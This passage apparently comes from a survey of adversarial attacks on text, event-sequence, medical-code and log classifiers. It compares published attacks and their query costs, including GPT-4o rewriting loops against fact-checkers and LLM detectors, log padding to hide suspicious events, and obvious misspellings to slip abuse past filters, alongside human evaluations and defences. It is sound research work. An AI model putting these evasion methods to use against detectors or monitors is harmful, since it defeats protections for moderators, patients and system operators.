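In the black-box tests, the attacker's model had the same design and training data as the victim but started from a different random seed. The attacker made no queries to the victim. This setup favors the attacker, since few attackers would have the victim's training data. The table shows how often the victim correctly predicted the next type of event.

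| Data | No attack | Black-box | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping activity on Taobao | 43.70% | 15.97% | 9.21% |
| Twitter activity | 60.45% | 56.56% | 55.84% |
| Electricity use | 92.95% | 91.87% | 87.96% |
| Health | 63.68% | 61.67% | 42.64% |

The black-box attack did serious damage only on the shopping data, but it had more effect on predictions of when the next event would happen. Their average error rose from 0.036 to 0.123 on the health data and from 0.005 to 0.053 on the electricity data. Two attacks borrowed from image research made the predicted times on the shopping data more accurate.

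The effect of training the victim on altered sequences varied by dataset. After the victim was trained against one of the image attacks, its accuracy under black-box PERMTPP rose from 15.97% to 41.52% on the shopping data but fell from 61.67% to 49.83% on the health data.

PERMTPP reads the whole sequence before it chooses a new order. Someone with access to the stored records could apply the result, but a shopper would have to know all 51 actions in advance and then perform them on schedule.

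### Health records and logs

Health records are a partial exception to the rule that events have no synonyms. Hospitals record diagnoses and drugs with codes that form a tree, so related codes share a branch. *SurvAttack* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues, 2024) uses these branches to build sets of candidate codes. Codes on the same branch may exclude each other, as type 1 and type 2 diabetes almost always do, so the attack keeps only those that often occur in the same patients as the original code. This makes an added code plausible but not equivalent to the original.

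The victim models estimate how soon a patient will develop acute kidney injury. SurvAttack has access to these estimates. It tests the effect of removing each code or adding a related one, then makes the most effective changes first. One model ranked 69% of comparable pairs of patients correctly, and SurvAttack cut this to 6%. A version of PWWS, the greedy attack on text, cut it to 7%, so most of this drop didn't depend on the new method.

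This result probably does not expose a weakness in the model. The diagnosis that SurvAttack added most often was a heart attack, and Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues note that heart attacks make kidney injury 2.6 times as likely. Adding this false diagnosis to a patient's history changes the correct answer, so the model's estimate should change too.

Attackers can hide suspicious events in system logs by padding the logs with ordinary ones. The detector in *NLLog* (2026) represents a session by a weighted average over its events, so ordinary events dilute suspicious ones. With equal weights, five suspicious events make up 25% of a 20-event session, but only 5% after someone adds 80 ordinary events. Spammers similarly added words common in legitimate email to get past filters. *NLLog* treats padding as a stronger practical threat than tampering with retraining data. Many log studies don't test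 such attacks, and *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) assumes that logs and timestamps are trustworthy.

*A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026) argues that the most serious attacks on recommender systems that use people's past choices are those that imitate real users. Defences that look only for unusual statistics could miss such attacks.

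### What each change costs

The table compares the main attacks by what they may change and what that would cost a real attacker.

| Input | Allowed changes | Queries to the victim | Main cost or obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card histories | Add purchases, or replace past ones | None | Labelled customer data, and the price of each purchase |
| Program calls | Add up to 70 calls per 140 | 143 on average, labels only | A slower program |
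| Timed events | Shift times, which may change the order | None | The victim's training data, and control over when events happen |
| Medical codes | Add, remove or replace codes | At least one per code, with scores | Access to the hospital's records |

A test can badly underestimate the risk if its attack ignores such limits during the search. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured this in *FraudBench* on single financial records, using attackers with full access to a neural network. In loan applications, the monthly instalment has to match the loan's other terms, and the applicant can't change data held by a credit bureau. When the attack ignored these rules and the researchers discarded impossible records afterwards, an average of 3.7 successful records remained, compared with 2,832.3 when the attack followed the rules throughout its search.

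A record may be valid even though the attacker can't create it. On a dataset of online payments, Zeng and colleagues found that making the attack produce valid records increased the number of successes, but restricting it to fields the attacker controls reduced that number again. Attacks that replace past card purchases have the same problem, because the altered history may look normal even though no customer could produce it.

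## Attacks that rewrite, train or rehearse elsewhere to save queries

An attacker can save queries by doing most of the work before contacting the victim. Spammers did this with good-word lists, and the attacks on card histories did it with a surrogate. Some newer attacks on text have a language model rewrite the whole text, so that each query tests a complete new version instead of one changed word. Others train a model in advance to propose replacements that work on a particular victim, or develop the text on a surrogate and send the victim only the finished version. All of these attacks reduce the number of queries per text, but training can use far more queries than it later saves, and published averages often omit the training queries.

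### Ten yes-or-no answers

Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, tested rewriting attacks on automatic fact-checkers. These systems take a short claim, search for evidence, compare the claim with it, and answer "true" or "false". The attacker sees only that answer and may query the fact-checker up to ten times per claim.

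The attack uses two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o:

1. The first copy rewrites the claim.
2. The attacker's own software checks that the rewrite is fluent and still makes the same assertion.
3. The fact-checker classifies the rewrite. If the answer is wrong and the rewrite has passed every check, the attack stops.
4. Otherwise, the second copy reads the results so far and revises the first copy's instructions for the next attempt.

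The published algorithm queries the fact-checker even when a rewrite has already failed the attacker's own checks. LBA avoids such wasted queries by discarding poor texts before sending them to the victim.

Bethany and colleagues used 500 political statements rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. They attacked three modern systems and an older one, ClaimBuster, which looks for evidence by matching words. Of the modern systems, Perplexity's Sonar model searches the web itself, while ICL and Verifact combine Google searches with a language model (Qwen2-VL-72B for ICL and GPT-4o-mini for Verifact). The last four columns show attack success rates.

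| Victim | Accuracy before attack | Fixed instructions | Revised instructions | Revised, with defence | Best word-level attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.20% | 14.55% | 19.95% | 10.43% | 1.16% |
| ICL | 71.20% | 20.11% | 30.35% | 10.57% | 3.90% |
| Verifact | 82.40% | 35.92% | 40.34% | 20.77% | 2.18% |
| ClaimBuster | 61.00% | 95.02% | 97.02% | 58.28% | 26.56% |

These rates appear to cover only claims that the victim had classified correctly. For example, Perplexity's 19.95% matches 86 successes out of 431 such claims.

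ClaimBuster's 97.02% includes cases where the system answered that it had too little information, which Bethany and colleagues counted as errors. ClaimBuster often gave this answer for reworded claims because the words no longer matched its evidence. Avoiding the label "false" may satisfy someone spreading a false claim, but it is a much weaker result than getting the label "true".

With fixed instructions, the attacker still gets ten attempts and stops at the first success. Revising the instructions added 5 percentage points against Perplexity, 10 against ICL and 4 against Verifact. Perplexity was the most robust victim, but revision helped only about half as much against it as against ICL, which conflicts with Bethany and colleagues' conclusion that revision helps most against the most robust victims.

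Some of the successes may be due to chance. A system that combines a language model with live web searches can give different answers to the same question. If it gave a wrong answer to an unaltered claim 2% of the time, it would get $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or 18%, of claims wrong at least once in ten attempts. Bethany and colleagues don't report sending the original claims ten times, so we can't tell how much of the 14.55% against Perplexity comes from rewriting.

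The defence has a language model restate each incoming claim in plainer words before the fact-checker sees it. This cut the attack's success rate against ICL by 65.18% and roughly halved it against Perplexity and Verifact. However, the attacker had no chance to adapt to the defence, and the published results don't show how restating affects accuracy on ordinary claims.

The attack cost between $0.30 and $0.50 per claim, mostly for the attacker's own language models. At the Amazon rate quoted earlier, $0.30 would buy 1,000 short sentiment queries. Rewriting therefore makes sense for an attacker who faces a strict query limit or a risk of detection, but not for one who only wants to save money.

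### Why 3.90% is an unequal comparison

Bethany and colleagues contrast these results with four word-level attacks, including TextFooler, whose best success rate against a modern fact-checker was 3.90%. These attacks need probabilities, which the fact-checkers don't return, so the researchers ran them against a surrogate, a classifier trained on similar political statements, and tested the resulting texts on the fact-checkers. The rewriting attack could use up to ten of the fact-checker's answers per claim, while the word-level attacks used none. The surrogate also classified each claim by its wording alone, without looking for evidence, so it probably relied on different cues from the fact-checkers.

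The word-level attacks were apparently also limited to ten queries to the surrogate, although an attacker can query a surrogate freely. The average claim has 103 characters, or perhaps 17 words, so TextFooler would run out of queries while ranking the words.

Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unequal. They argue that rewriting accounts for most of the gap, based on the version with fixed instructions. But that version also queries the real victim, so its results can't separate the effect of rewriting from that of access. A fairer test would give ten direct queries to a word-level attack that needs only labels. Such an attack might still do badly, since PivotAttack and its rivals had low success rates on long reviews even with 100 queries.

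*CAMOUFLAGE* (2025), an earlier attack on misinformation detectors, also rewrites claims for an attacker who sees only the final decision.

### Lies into truths, but not truths into lies

A language model's rewrites may push a classifier much more easily in one direction than the other. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) compared how well people and Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, could fool a classifier that judges whether a personal story is true or invented. Each attacker could rewrite a story up to ten times and saw the classifier's label and confidence after each attempt.

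| Task | Llama 3.3 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Make an invented story look true | 90.6% | 52.7% |
| Make a true story look invented | 4.2% | 52.2% |

Llama needed 2.4 attempts on average to reach its best version of an invented story, while people needed 4.2. The classifier had been at least 80% confident about every original story, so the successes weren't just borderline cases. Pfründer and colleagues suggest that the language model makes generic changes that the classifier associates with truth, whatever the task, while people target specific signs of deception.

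An average over both tasks would hide this difference. Bethany and colleagues also attacked in both directions, but about 85% of the statements in their source dataset are false, and they don't report the directions separately. Their overall rates may therefore be a poor measure of how easily the attack makes a true claim look false.

### An attacker trained on its victim

A general language model can rewrite text without preparation for a particular victim, whereas a trained attacker first learns from many attacks which changes a victim is sensitive to. *Learning to Attack* (2020) did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. The method worked with either scores or labels. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) also used reinforcement learning, training a paraphrasing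 model to produce misclassified texts without a search.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, trained a version of BERT to propose replacements. Its victims were BERT classifiers for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. During training, the attacker replaces randomly chosen words in a pair of sentences $x$ to make $x'$, and receives the reward

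$$r = C(y \mid x) - C(y \mid x').$$

$C$ is the victim's probability for the correct label $y$, so a replacement gets a higher reward the more it lowers this probability. The method can also reward semantic similarity, but the tested version gave this no weight. Training adjusts only about 0.6 million of the attacker's 109.5 million parameters.

The attack ranks only the words in the second sentence, using TextFooler's method, and tries up to 40 of the trained model's suggestions for each of the top three words. The table shows the victim's accuracy after the attack and the average number of queries. The two MNLI tests differ in whether their sentences come from sources that appeared in the training data.

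| Data | RL-ATTACK | Same attacker, untrained | BERT-Attack | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.03%, 13 | 5.73%, 18 | 5.73%, 16 | 4.00%, 60 |
| MNLI, same sources | 0.90%, 15 | 3.00%, 14 | 7.90%, 19 | 9.60%, 78 |
| MNLI, new sources | 0.80%, 16 | 2.10%, 32 | 7.00%, 24 | 8.30%, 86 |

The abstract's claim of about 2% accuracy "within 20 queries" refers to these averages. The attack had no limit of 20 queries, and trying 40 suggestions for each of three words could take 120. The attack would fail more often under a strict limit of 20.

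The attack also achieves most of its success without training. The untrained attacker reduces the victim's accuracy to 5.73% or less, and on one of the MNLI tests it needs slightly fewer queries than the trained one. The attack's strength probably comes from its candidate replacements, which can be any token in BERT's vocabulary. In one example, it fooled the victim by changing a full stop to the letter "g".

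Chen and colleagues leave the training queries out of their count because they train against models that run offline with little compute. In the classifier experiments, however, they trained against the victim itself, and an attacker with a free copy of the victim has no need to save queries. These experiments don't test whether changes learned on a different model also work on the victim.

### One hundred queries for two thousand texts

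An altered text transfers if it was made to fool one model and also fools another. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-task Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Model with Few-shot Queries*, rely on transfer in CEMA, an attack on systems that perform several tasks, such as classifying a text and translating it. It spends its whole budget on building surrogates:

1. Query the victim once with each of 100 texts and record all its outputs.
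2. Convert each text and its outputs into vectors, join the vectors, and sort the 100 results into two clusters.
3. Train a surrogate to predict a text's cluster.
4. Attack the surrogate with three existing methods, and discard any altered text whose similarity to the original is below 0.8.
5. Train further surrogates, each on a random 80% of the data, and choose the altered text that fools the most of them.

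The surrogates learn one broad distinction rather than the victim's own classes. Wang and colleagues assume that an edit which moves a text from one side of this distinction to the other will also change the victim's more detailed answer.

They tested the attack on 2,210 film-review sentences with five levels of sentiment and 2,000 short messages with six emotions. With 100 queries in total, success rates against four small classifiers ranged from 59.6% to 80.8%. The averages over all eight combinations of classifier and dataset are:

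| Total queries | 10 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 43% | 60% | 68% | 77% | 81% |

None of the competing attacks exceeded 47.1%, although they averaged 7 to 38 queries per text. They included HQA-Attack and LeapAttack, which need hundreds of queries to work well. CEMA can also misspell words, while many of the competing attacks can only replace them.

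The success rates are hard to interpret. Half of the combinations apply an emotion classifier to film reviews or a sentiment classifier to the emotion messages. The texts have no correct labels for those tasks, so success can only mean that the prediction changed. On the five-level scale, a change from "positive" to "very positive" counts as a success.

The 43% achieved with ten queries suggests that many texts are easy to disrupt without knowing much about the victim. A test on ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which are larger models, supports this. Random typos, which need no queries, succeeded on 14% to 18% of texts. CEMA succeeded on 32% to 39%, so its surrogates roughly doubled the success rate.

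The 100 queried texts came from the set that the attack later altered. When Wang and colleagues took the queried texts from the other dataset, the average success rate against the small classifiers fell from 68% to 54%. The lower rate is still substantial, and probably closer to what an outsider could achieve.

Using several attack methods also matters, as the average success rate was 37% with only one. Wang and colleagues prove that adding methods can't reduce the chance that at least one altered version fools the victim. But the attacker sends only one version, so success also depends on using the surrogates to select one that works, which the proof doesn't cover.

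### Counting every query

If an attacker makes $T$ queries in preparation, shares them over $M$ texts and then makes $q$ queries per text, the total cost per text is

$$\frac{T}{M} + q.$$

For CEMA, $T$ is 100. Spread over 2,000 texts, preparation takes 0.05 queries per text. Sending the finished text to the victim adds one query, for a total of 1.05 per text.

Chen and colleagues don't report $T$ for their classifier experiments, so the table uses a rough estimate of 1.1 million queries. The estimate is for one pass through the SNLI training set, which has about 550,000 sentence pairs, with one query for each original pair and one for each altered pair. For the rewriting attack on fact-checkers, the table shows the maximum number of queries.

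| Attack | 1 text | 100 texts | 2,000 texts | 100,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, no preparation | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| CEMA | 101 | 2 | 1.05 | 1.001 |
| RL-ATTACK on SNLI, one training pass | 1,100,013 | 11,013 | 563 | 24 |
| Same attacker, untrained | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

These attacks had different victims and success rates, so the table compares only the number of queries they used. Training saves five queries per SNLI text, so an attacker would have to attack 220,000 texts to save as many queries as training used. Compared with TextFooler, which used 60 queries per text, the attacker would have to attack about 23,400. A shorter training run would lower both numbers in proportion.

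The preparation is useful only until the victim changes, as with a spammer's good-word list. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) makes this point about XARELLO, an attack that trains against its victim in advance. $M$ is therefore the number of texts the attacker can send between updates. Frequent retraining hurts an attack that needs a million training queries far more than one that needs 100.

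The type of query also matters. CEMA's 100 queries are unaltered texts, which look like ordinary use. Rewriting attacks send several versions of the same claim in a row, and training-based attacks send a huge number of damaged sentences.

### GPT-4o, GPT-5 and the models nobody has tested

Most victims in this literature are small classifiers, but several studies have attacked larger language models. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) attacked GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B as detectors of spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. A language model rewrote each text, with up to eight rounds of feedback on whether the label had changed. In a more elaborate version, other language models analysed each failure and wrote new instructions.

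When GPT-4o was both attacker and victim, the simple version succeeded on 25% to 92% of texts, depending on the task, and the elaborate version on 47% to 97%. The elaborate version doubled the success rate on text-message spam but added less than five percentage points on every other task. The elaborate version cost $0.070 per text, compared with $0.015 for the simple one. When GPT-4o attacked Llama-3-70B, the elaborate version succeeded on 48% to 93% of texts.

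Between 68% and 100% of the successful texts also fooled classifiers that were not used in the attack. However, Sultana and colleagues found that some rewrites had softened the original. Any classifier should change its label for a message that is no longer hateful, so some of these transfers may be correct answers.

*Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026) had GPT-4o disguise mathematics problems at three levels of difficulty, without feedback from the classifiers that then tried to recognise them. GPT-5 was right 98% of the time at the first two levels and 64% at the hardest, where the problems looked like software bug reports. The smaller GPT-5-Nano scored 93%, 64% and 34%. GPT-4o, an older model, could therefore mislead GPT-5 on about a third of the hardest problems. An attacker who could see the classifier's answers might do better, but this test doesn't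 measure that.

The other large victim models are older or smaller. They include the models inside the fact-checkers, Claude 3.5, and the model that Guo and colleagues call GPT-4o in their word-level tests. None of these studies tests a few-query attack with feedback on a classifier built from one of the leading models of late 2026. Newer victims may be harder to fool, but attackers can also use newer models to generate the rewrites, so results for GPT-4o are a poor guide to those models.

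## Whether the altered text still means the same

If an attack turns a good review into a bad one, the classifier is right to change its answer and has not been fooled. In one of TextFooler's successful attacks on BERT, the original review praised a film for delivering a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". The attack changed this phrase to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's label changed from positive to negative. The altered sentence is hard to follow, but most readers who understood it would agree with BERT.

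Attacks tend to find altered texts whose meaning has changed. A good sentiment classifier has learned what separates praise from complaint, so the replacements most likely to flip its label include some that turn one into the other. Word-vector thresholds and sentence encoders are meant to filter out these replacements. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) gives the usual reason for relying on such measures, which is that asking people is inefficient and expensive.

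### A stricter TextFooler

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) did an early check on these filters in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. They paired successful texts from TextFooler and from the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues with their originals, and showed each pair to ten paid online workers. The workers rated how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below the researchers' threshold of 4 ("agree").

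Alzantot and colleagues had reported that people found their altered texts similar to the originals. The wording of the question may explain the difference. Morris and colleagues point out that two sentences that share nearly all their words look similar even if one changed word gives them different meanings.

They then used workers' ratings to find stricter filter settings. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement to 0.9, and between the encodings of the original and altered texts to 0.98. They also rejected any altered text in which a grammar checker found new errors. The table shows the effect on TextFooler's attacks against BERT.

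| Texts | Meaning rating, original filters | Meaning rating, strict filters | Success, original filters | Success, strict filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The word threshold lowered the attack's success rate the most. Without it, the strict attack succeeded on 52.9% of short film reviews, compared with 28.7% without the sentence threshold and 11.6% without the grammar check.

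More than 10.6% of the short reviews may have had a valid altered version, because strict filters also reject good changes. TextFooler flipped the label of one review by changing "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which keeps the sense well enough, but the strict version found nothing for that review. The true share of valid successes probably lies between the two columns.

### What 378 readers made of nine attacks

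*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a much larger survey of 378 adults. It tested nine word-level attacks on DistilBERT classifiers of film and business reviews, using texts of at most 50 words. Each person first read five altered and five unaltered texts in random order, labelled each as positive or negative, and guessed whether a computer had changed it. These labels are a better test of an attack's success than judgments of meaning, because a review can lose some of its meaning and still be clearly negative.

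In a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people chose the correct label for 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals. The researchers count the other 28.14% of altered texts as changed in class by the attacks, but people also mislabelled 11.22% of the originals, so the alterations account for a drop of about 17 percentage points. People suspected computer changes in 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals.

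The results varied widely between attacks. This table shows six of the nine, with the source of their replacement words.

| Attack | Source of replacements | Correctly labelled by people |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | 85.9% |
| Faster version of the genetic attack | Counter-fitted vectors | 84.2% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT | 71.1% |
| Particle swarm | HowNet | 63.5% |
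| BAE | BERT | 55.4% |

Guessing between two classes would be right 50% of the time, so people could learn almost nothing about the original opinion from BAE's altered reviews. The HowNet result is also a reason to doubt some of the highest success rates in this field. In the comparison by Yoo and colleagues, greedy search succeeded almost three times as often with candidates from HowNet as with candidates from counter-fitted vectors. Some of the extra successes were probably reviews whose sentiment had really changed.

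Changes may be harder to spot in long documents. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), people with academic writing experience knew that an attack had altered a paper and had to pick the most suspicious paragraph. They found synonym replacements especially hard to spot.

### A contest with two opposite rankings

*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which six teams tried to fool classifiers that detect misinformation. To rank the teams, the organisers used an automatic score that multiplied three numbers for each altered text: whether the label had changed, how similar the meaning was to the original's according to a trained metric, and how similar the spelling was.

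For one of the five tasks, organisers and participants also checked 100 successful attacks from each team by hand. The task was to classify whether passages from Wikipedia support a claim, and the victim model was a version of RoBERTa (a relative of BERT) that had been trained to resist attacks.

| Team | Predictions changed | Automatic similarity of meaning | Meaning kept, according to people | Average queries |
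|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | 100% | 0.82 | 11% | Not reported |
| TextTrojaners | 100% | 0.84 | 7% | 499 |
| Palöri | 100% | 0.68 | 14% | 118 |
| TurQUaz | 100% | 0.75 | 62% | 91 |
| MMU_NLP | 68% | 0.78 | 96% | 201 |
| SINAI | 50% | 0.89 | 99% | 43 |

OpenFact and TextTrojaners came first and second in the automatic ranking over all tasks, and SINAI came last. In the human ranking, SINAI came first and the other two were at the bottom. Multiplying the second and fourth columns gives a rough rate of real success: 7% for TextTrojaners, 50% for SINAI and 65% for MMU_NLP. SINAI swapped letters for characters that look almost the same, so people read the same words.

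Fact-checking is an unusually hard case for word replacement. Changing a year from 1990 to 1991 alters the claim, whereas a film review would still express the same opinion after such an edit. But the automatic measure should have detected these changes in meaning, and it gave TextTrojaners a higher similarity score than TurQUaz or MMU_NLP.

The TextTrojaners team later examined its own result in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) report that people found a changed meaning in 63% of the team's altered texts and no sense in another 30%. They blame the masked language model, which proposes words that fit the sentence whether or not they resemble the original word, and suspect that deleting words caused much of the nonsense. They still claim in the abstract a success rate above 99% with meaning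 preserved, but their analysis puts the overall success rate at 97.16%, and only the automatic scores suggest that the meaning survived.

An attack that tries hundreds of texts may also end with one that the victim model gets wrong and the similarity measure wrongly scores as close in meaning to the original. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) therefore proposes attacking these measures directly to test how reliable they are.

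### Correcting LBA's success rate

Recent hard-label attacks aren't always tested for whether they preserve meaning. In the *PivotAttack* survey, ten computer science students were asked to predict which words the attack would pick as important, which they could do well even if the altered texts made no sense.

Guo and colleagues tested whether LBA's altered texts kept their class. GPT-4o labelled texts from attacks with the smallest budgets (50 queries for short film reviews and 400 for IMDB). Ten volunteers labelled 50 texts per dataset from attacks with larger budgets (100 and 700 queries). The table shows how often the labels were correct.

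| Texts | GPT-4o on the originals | GPT-4o on LBA's texts | People on LBA's texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 91.5% | 66.2% | 70.4% |
| News stories | 89.4% | 87.4% | Not tested |
| Yelp reviews | 98.4% | 94.7% | Not tested |
| IMDB reviews | 93.3% | 91.9% | 90.6% |

Long reviews lose very little of their meaning. LBA changes about 4% of the words in an IMDB review, and the rest usually make the writer's opinion clear. But a 20-word review may express its opinion in a single word, which is the word an attacker most needs to change.

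With 50 queries, LBA fooled BERT on 90.66% of the short reviews. If a success counts only when GPT-4o still gives the original label, the rate is

$$0.9066 \times 0.662 \approx 0.60.$$

The same calculation for IMDB reviews, with 400 queries, gives 0.873 × 0.919, or 80%.

The 60% could be too low or too high. GPT-4o mislabelled 8.5% of the original short reviews, and dividing 0.662 by 0.915 to allow for this raises the corrected rate to 66%. But some of its correct labels may be lucky guesses. Suppose GPT-4o labels a review correctly whenever the sentiment has survived, and guesses otherwise. If $k$ is the share that survived, then $k + (1-k)/2 = 0.662$, so $k$ is 0.324 and the corrected rate falls to 29%.

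Multiplying LBA's 93.57% success rate with 100 queries by the human figure of 70.4% gives 66%, similar to the result of the first correction. However, the human figure comes from only 50 texts, and the volunteers didn't label the originals, so we can't tell how many of their errors came from the attack.

Keeping the class is also a low standard. GPT-4o rated only 38.0% of the short film reviews altered by LBA, and 15.5% of the news stories, as fully understandable. Guo and colleagues give no such rating for the originals, some of which may already have been hard to understand, but texts altered by the other four hard-label attacks scored even lower.

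### What a small budget does to meaning

Fewer queries usually mean larger changes, because most hard-label attacks start from a heavily altered text and use queries to bring it closer to the original. When Guo and colleagues raised the budget for news stories from 100 to 300 queries, the average semantic similarity of HQA-Attack's texts to the originals rose from 0.72 to 0.86. With a larger budget, an attacker can also choose among several texts that flip the label instead of having to accept almost any that does.

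It is less clear that changing more words reverses the opinion in more texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that people were more suspicious of texts with more changed words and thought them less clear, but labelled them just as accurately. This fits LBA's results on short reviews, where LBA changed 14.0% of the words and TextHoaxer 21.6%, yet GPT-4o gave the original label to 66.2% and 66.1% of their texts, respectively. In short reviews, the choice of words to change may therefore affect the meaning more than the number changed.

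On longer reviews, the evidence is mixed. The genetic hard-label attack changed 22.9% of the words in IMDB reviews, and GPT-4o gave the original label to only 61.0% of them, compared with 91.9% of LBA's. On Yelp, the genetic attack changed 34.2% of the words, but 92.6% of the reviews kept their label. A better test would have people label one attack's texts at several budgets, but none of these studies did that. Guo and colleagues used one budget for GPT-4o and another for the volunteers.

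A larger query budget can't make up for poor candidates, as TextTrojaners found with its 499 queries per text. It also helps little when the candidates are good. When Morris and colleagues kept their strict filters but replaced TextFooler's greedy search with a genetic one, the average number of queries per short film review rose from 27 to 4,432, but the success rate rose only from 10.6% to 12.0%. Strict filters therefore prevent many attacks from succeeding, although checking a candidate takes no queries.

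### Attackers who don't need to be subtle

All these studies assume that an altered text should read naturally. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, object that many real attackers have no reason to care whether it does. Someone who posts abuse wants the filter to miss it and the target to understand it, even if the alterations are obvious. *From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) had already called synonym and paraphrase attacks implausible for spammers and people posting on social media.

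Chen and colleagues rank fooling the classifier, keeping the harmful meaning and using few queries as an attacker's main goals, with small changes and fluent text as secondary ones. They tested this with a simple attack that makes obvious misspellings and adds unrelated words. Against a BERT classifier of offensive tweets that returned only labels, the attack succeeded 72.4% of the time with 18.5 queries on average, while BERT-Attack succeeded 56.8% of the time with 139 queries.

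Human annotators also scored how well the altered texts kept their harmful meaning, from 0 to 2. On toxic messages, the simple attack scored 1.98, TextFooler 0.87 and BERT-Attack 0.35. The simple attack's crude changes thus preserved the meaning far better than the other two attacks, which are meant to make more careful changes. The comparison of success rates is less fair, because TextFooler and BERT-Attack need the classifier's scores to rank words and had none here. The simple attack also worked poorly on two collections of spam email, where it succeeded only 1.1% and 6.5% of the time.

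The argument is strongest when readers want the content or can't avoid it. Morris and colleagues give the example of people who download an illegal copy of a document and don't mind that someone has altered it. The argument is weaker when the text has to persuade. Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news work better if they look natural, and awkward wording can give away a phishing email. Obvious changes are also a poor choice if a human moderator reads what the filter lets through.

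An attacker who doesn't need to be subtle still has to get the message across, so the corrections for lost meaning apply here too. Later work hasn't always put meaning ahead of subtlety. *Q-FAKER* (2025) takes its test data from Chen and colleagues' collection of security tasks, but measures the quality of its altered texts by encoder similarity, perplexity and grammatical errors. None of these directly shows whether a reader would still get the harmful message.

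## Classifiers trained or certified to withstand word changes

A classifier that changes its answer when "terrible" becomes "horrific" has not learned that the two words mean nearly the same thing. Its owner can teach it this through adversarial training, which involves attacking the classifier, adding the altered texts to the training data with their correct labels, and training it again. The owner repeats these steps because each round changes the classifier, and texts that fooled the old version may not expose the new version's weaknesses.

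Adversarial training is slow for text because each attack is a search. At TextFooler's average of 1,134 queries per IMDB review, attacking all 25,000 training reviews once would take about 28 million runs of the classifier, and every further round would take about as many again. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, ruled out adversarial training for this reason. As a baseline that needs less computation, they gave the classifier four extra copies of each training text with randomly chosen synonyms. This raised a convolutional network's accuracy under a genetic attack from 7.9% to 35.2%. Four copies cover little of the search space, since the median IMDB review had $10^{31}$ possible versions.

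Faster methods alter the word vectors inside the classifier instead of the words. Vectors, unlike words, can change by small amounts, so a defender with full access to the classifier can shift each one slightly in the direction that raises the error. A few of these gradient steps replace hundreds of trial substitutions. PGD and FreeLB work this way. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, compared them with two methods that train on real word replacements. The table shows the accuracy of RoBERTa on news stories under three attacks, the last of which misspells words. Without an attack, accuracy was between 92% and 95%.

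| Training | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.8% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| PGD | 22.3% | 30.0% | 38.8% |
| FreeLB | 24.6% | 28.3% | 44.0% |
| Adv-HotFlip (real replacements) | 21.3% | 26.8% | 37.6% |
| Augmentation (real replacements) | 23.7% | 39.1% | 49.7% |

All four methods helped, but TextFooler still succeeded against the best of them on about three-quarters of the stories it attacked. On film-review sentences, accuracy under TextFooler was 5.6% after PGD training and 5.4% after ordinary training. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) cites two earlier studies in which adversarial training worked well against the attack used in training and less well against others.

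A certificate is a proof that covers every change in a stated set, so it holds whatever attack is used and however many queries the attacker makes. The set is usually far too large to check text by text, and the methods below differ in how they avoid doing so.

### A box around each set of synonyms

Jia and colleagues used interval bound propagation, which follows ranges of numbers through a network:

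1. For each word, find the lowest and highest value of every vector coordinate among the word and its allowed substitutes. These ranges form a box that contains all their vectors.
2. At each layer, calculate the lowest and highest value that each output could take, given the ranges of its inputs.
3. If the correct class wins even with the worst final values, no combination of substitutes can change the prediction.

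The bounds can be much wider than the range of values the words actually produce. Suppose a word has the vector (0.4, 0.3) and its only substitute has (0.1, −0.2). A layer that doubles the first coordinate and subtracts the second gives 0.5 for the word and 0.4 for the substitute. But the box also contains the point (0.1, 0.3), which belongs to neither word and gives −0.1. If a negative value meant the wrong class, the method could not certify this text, even though both words give the right class.

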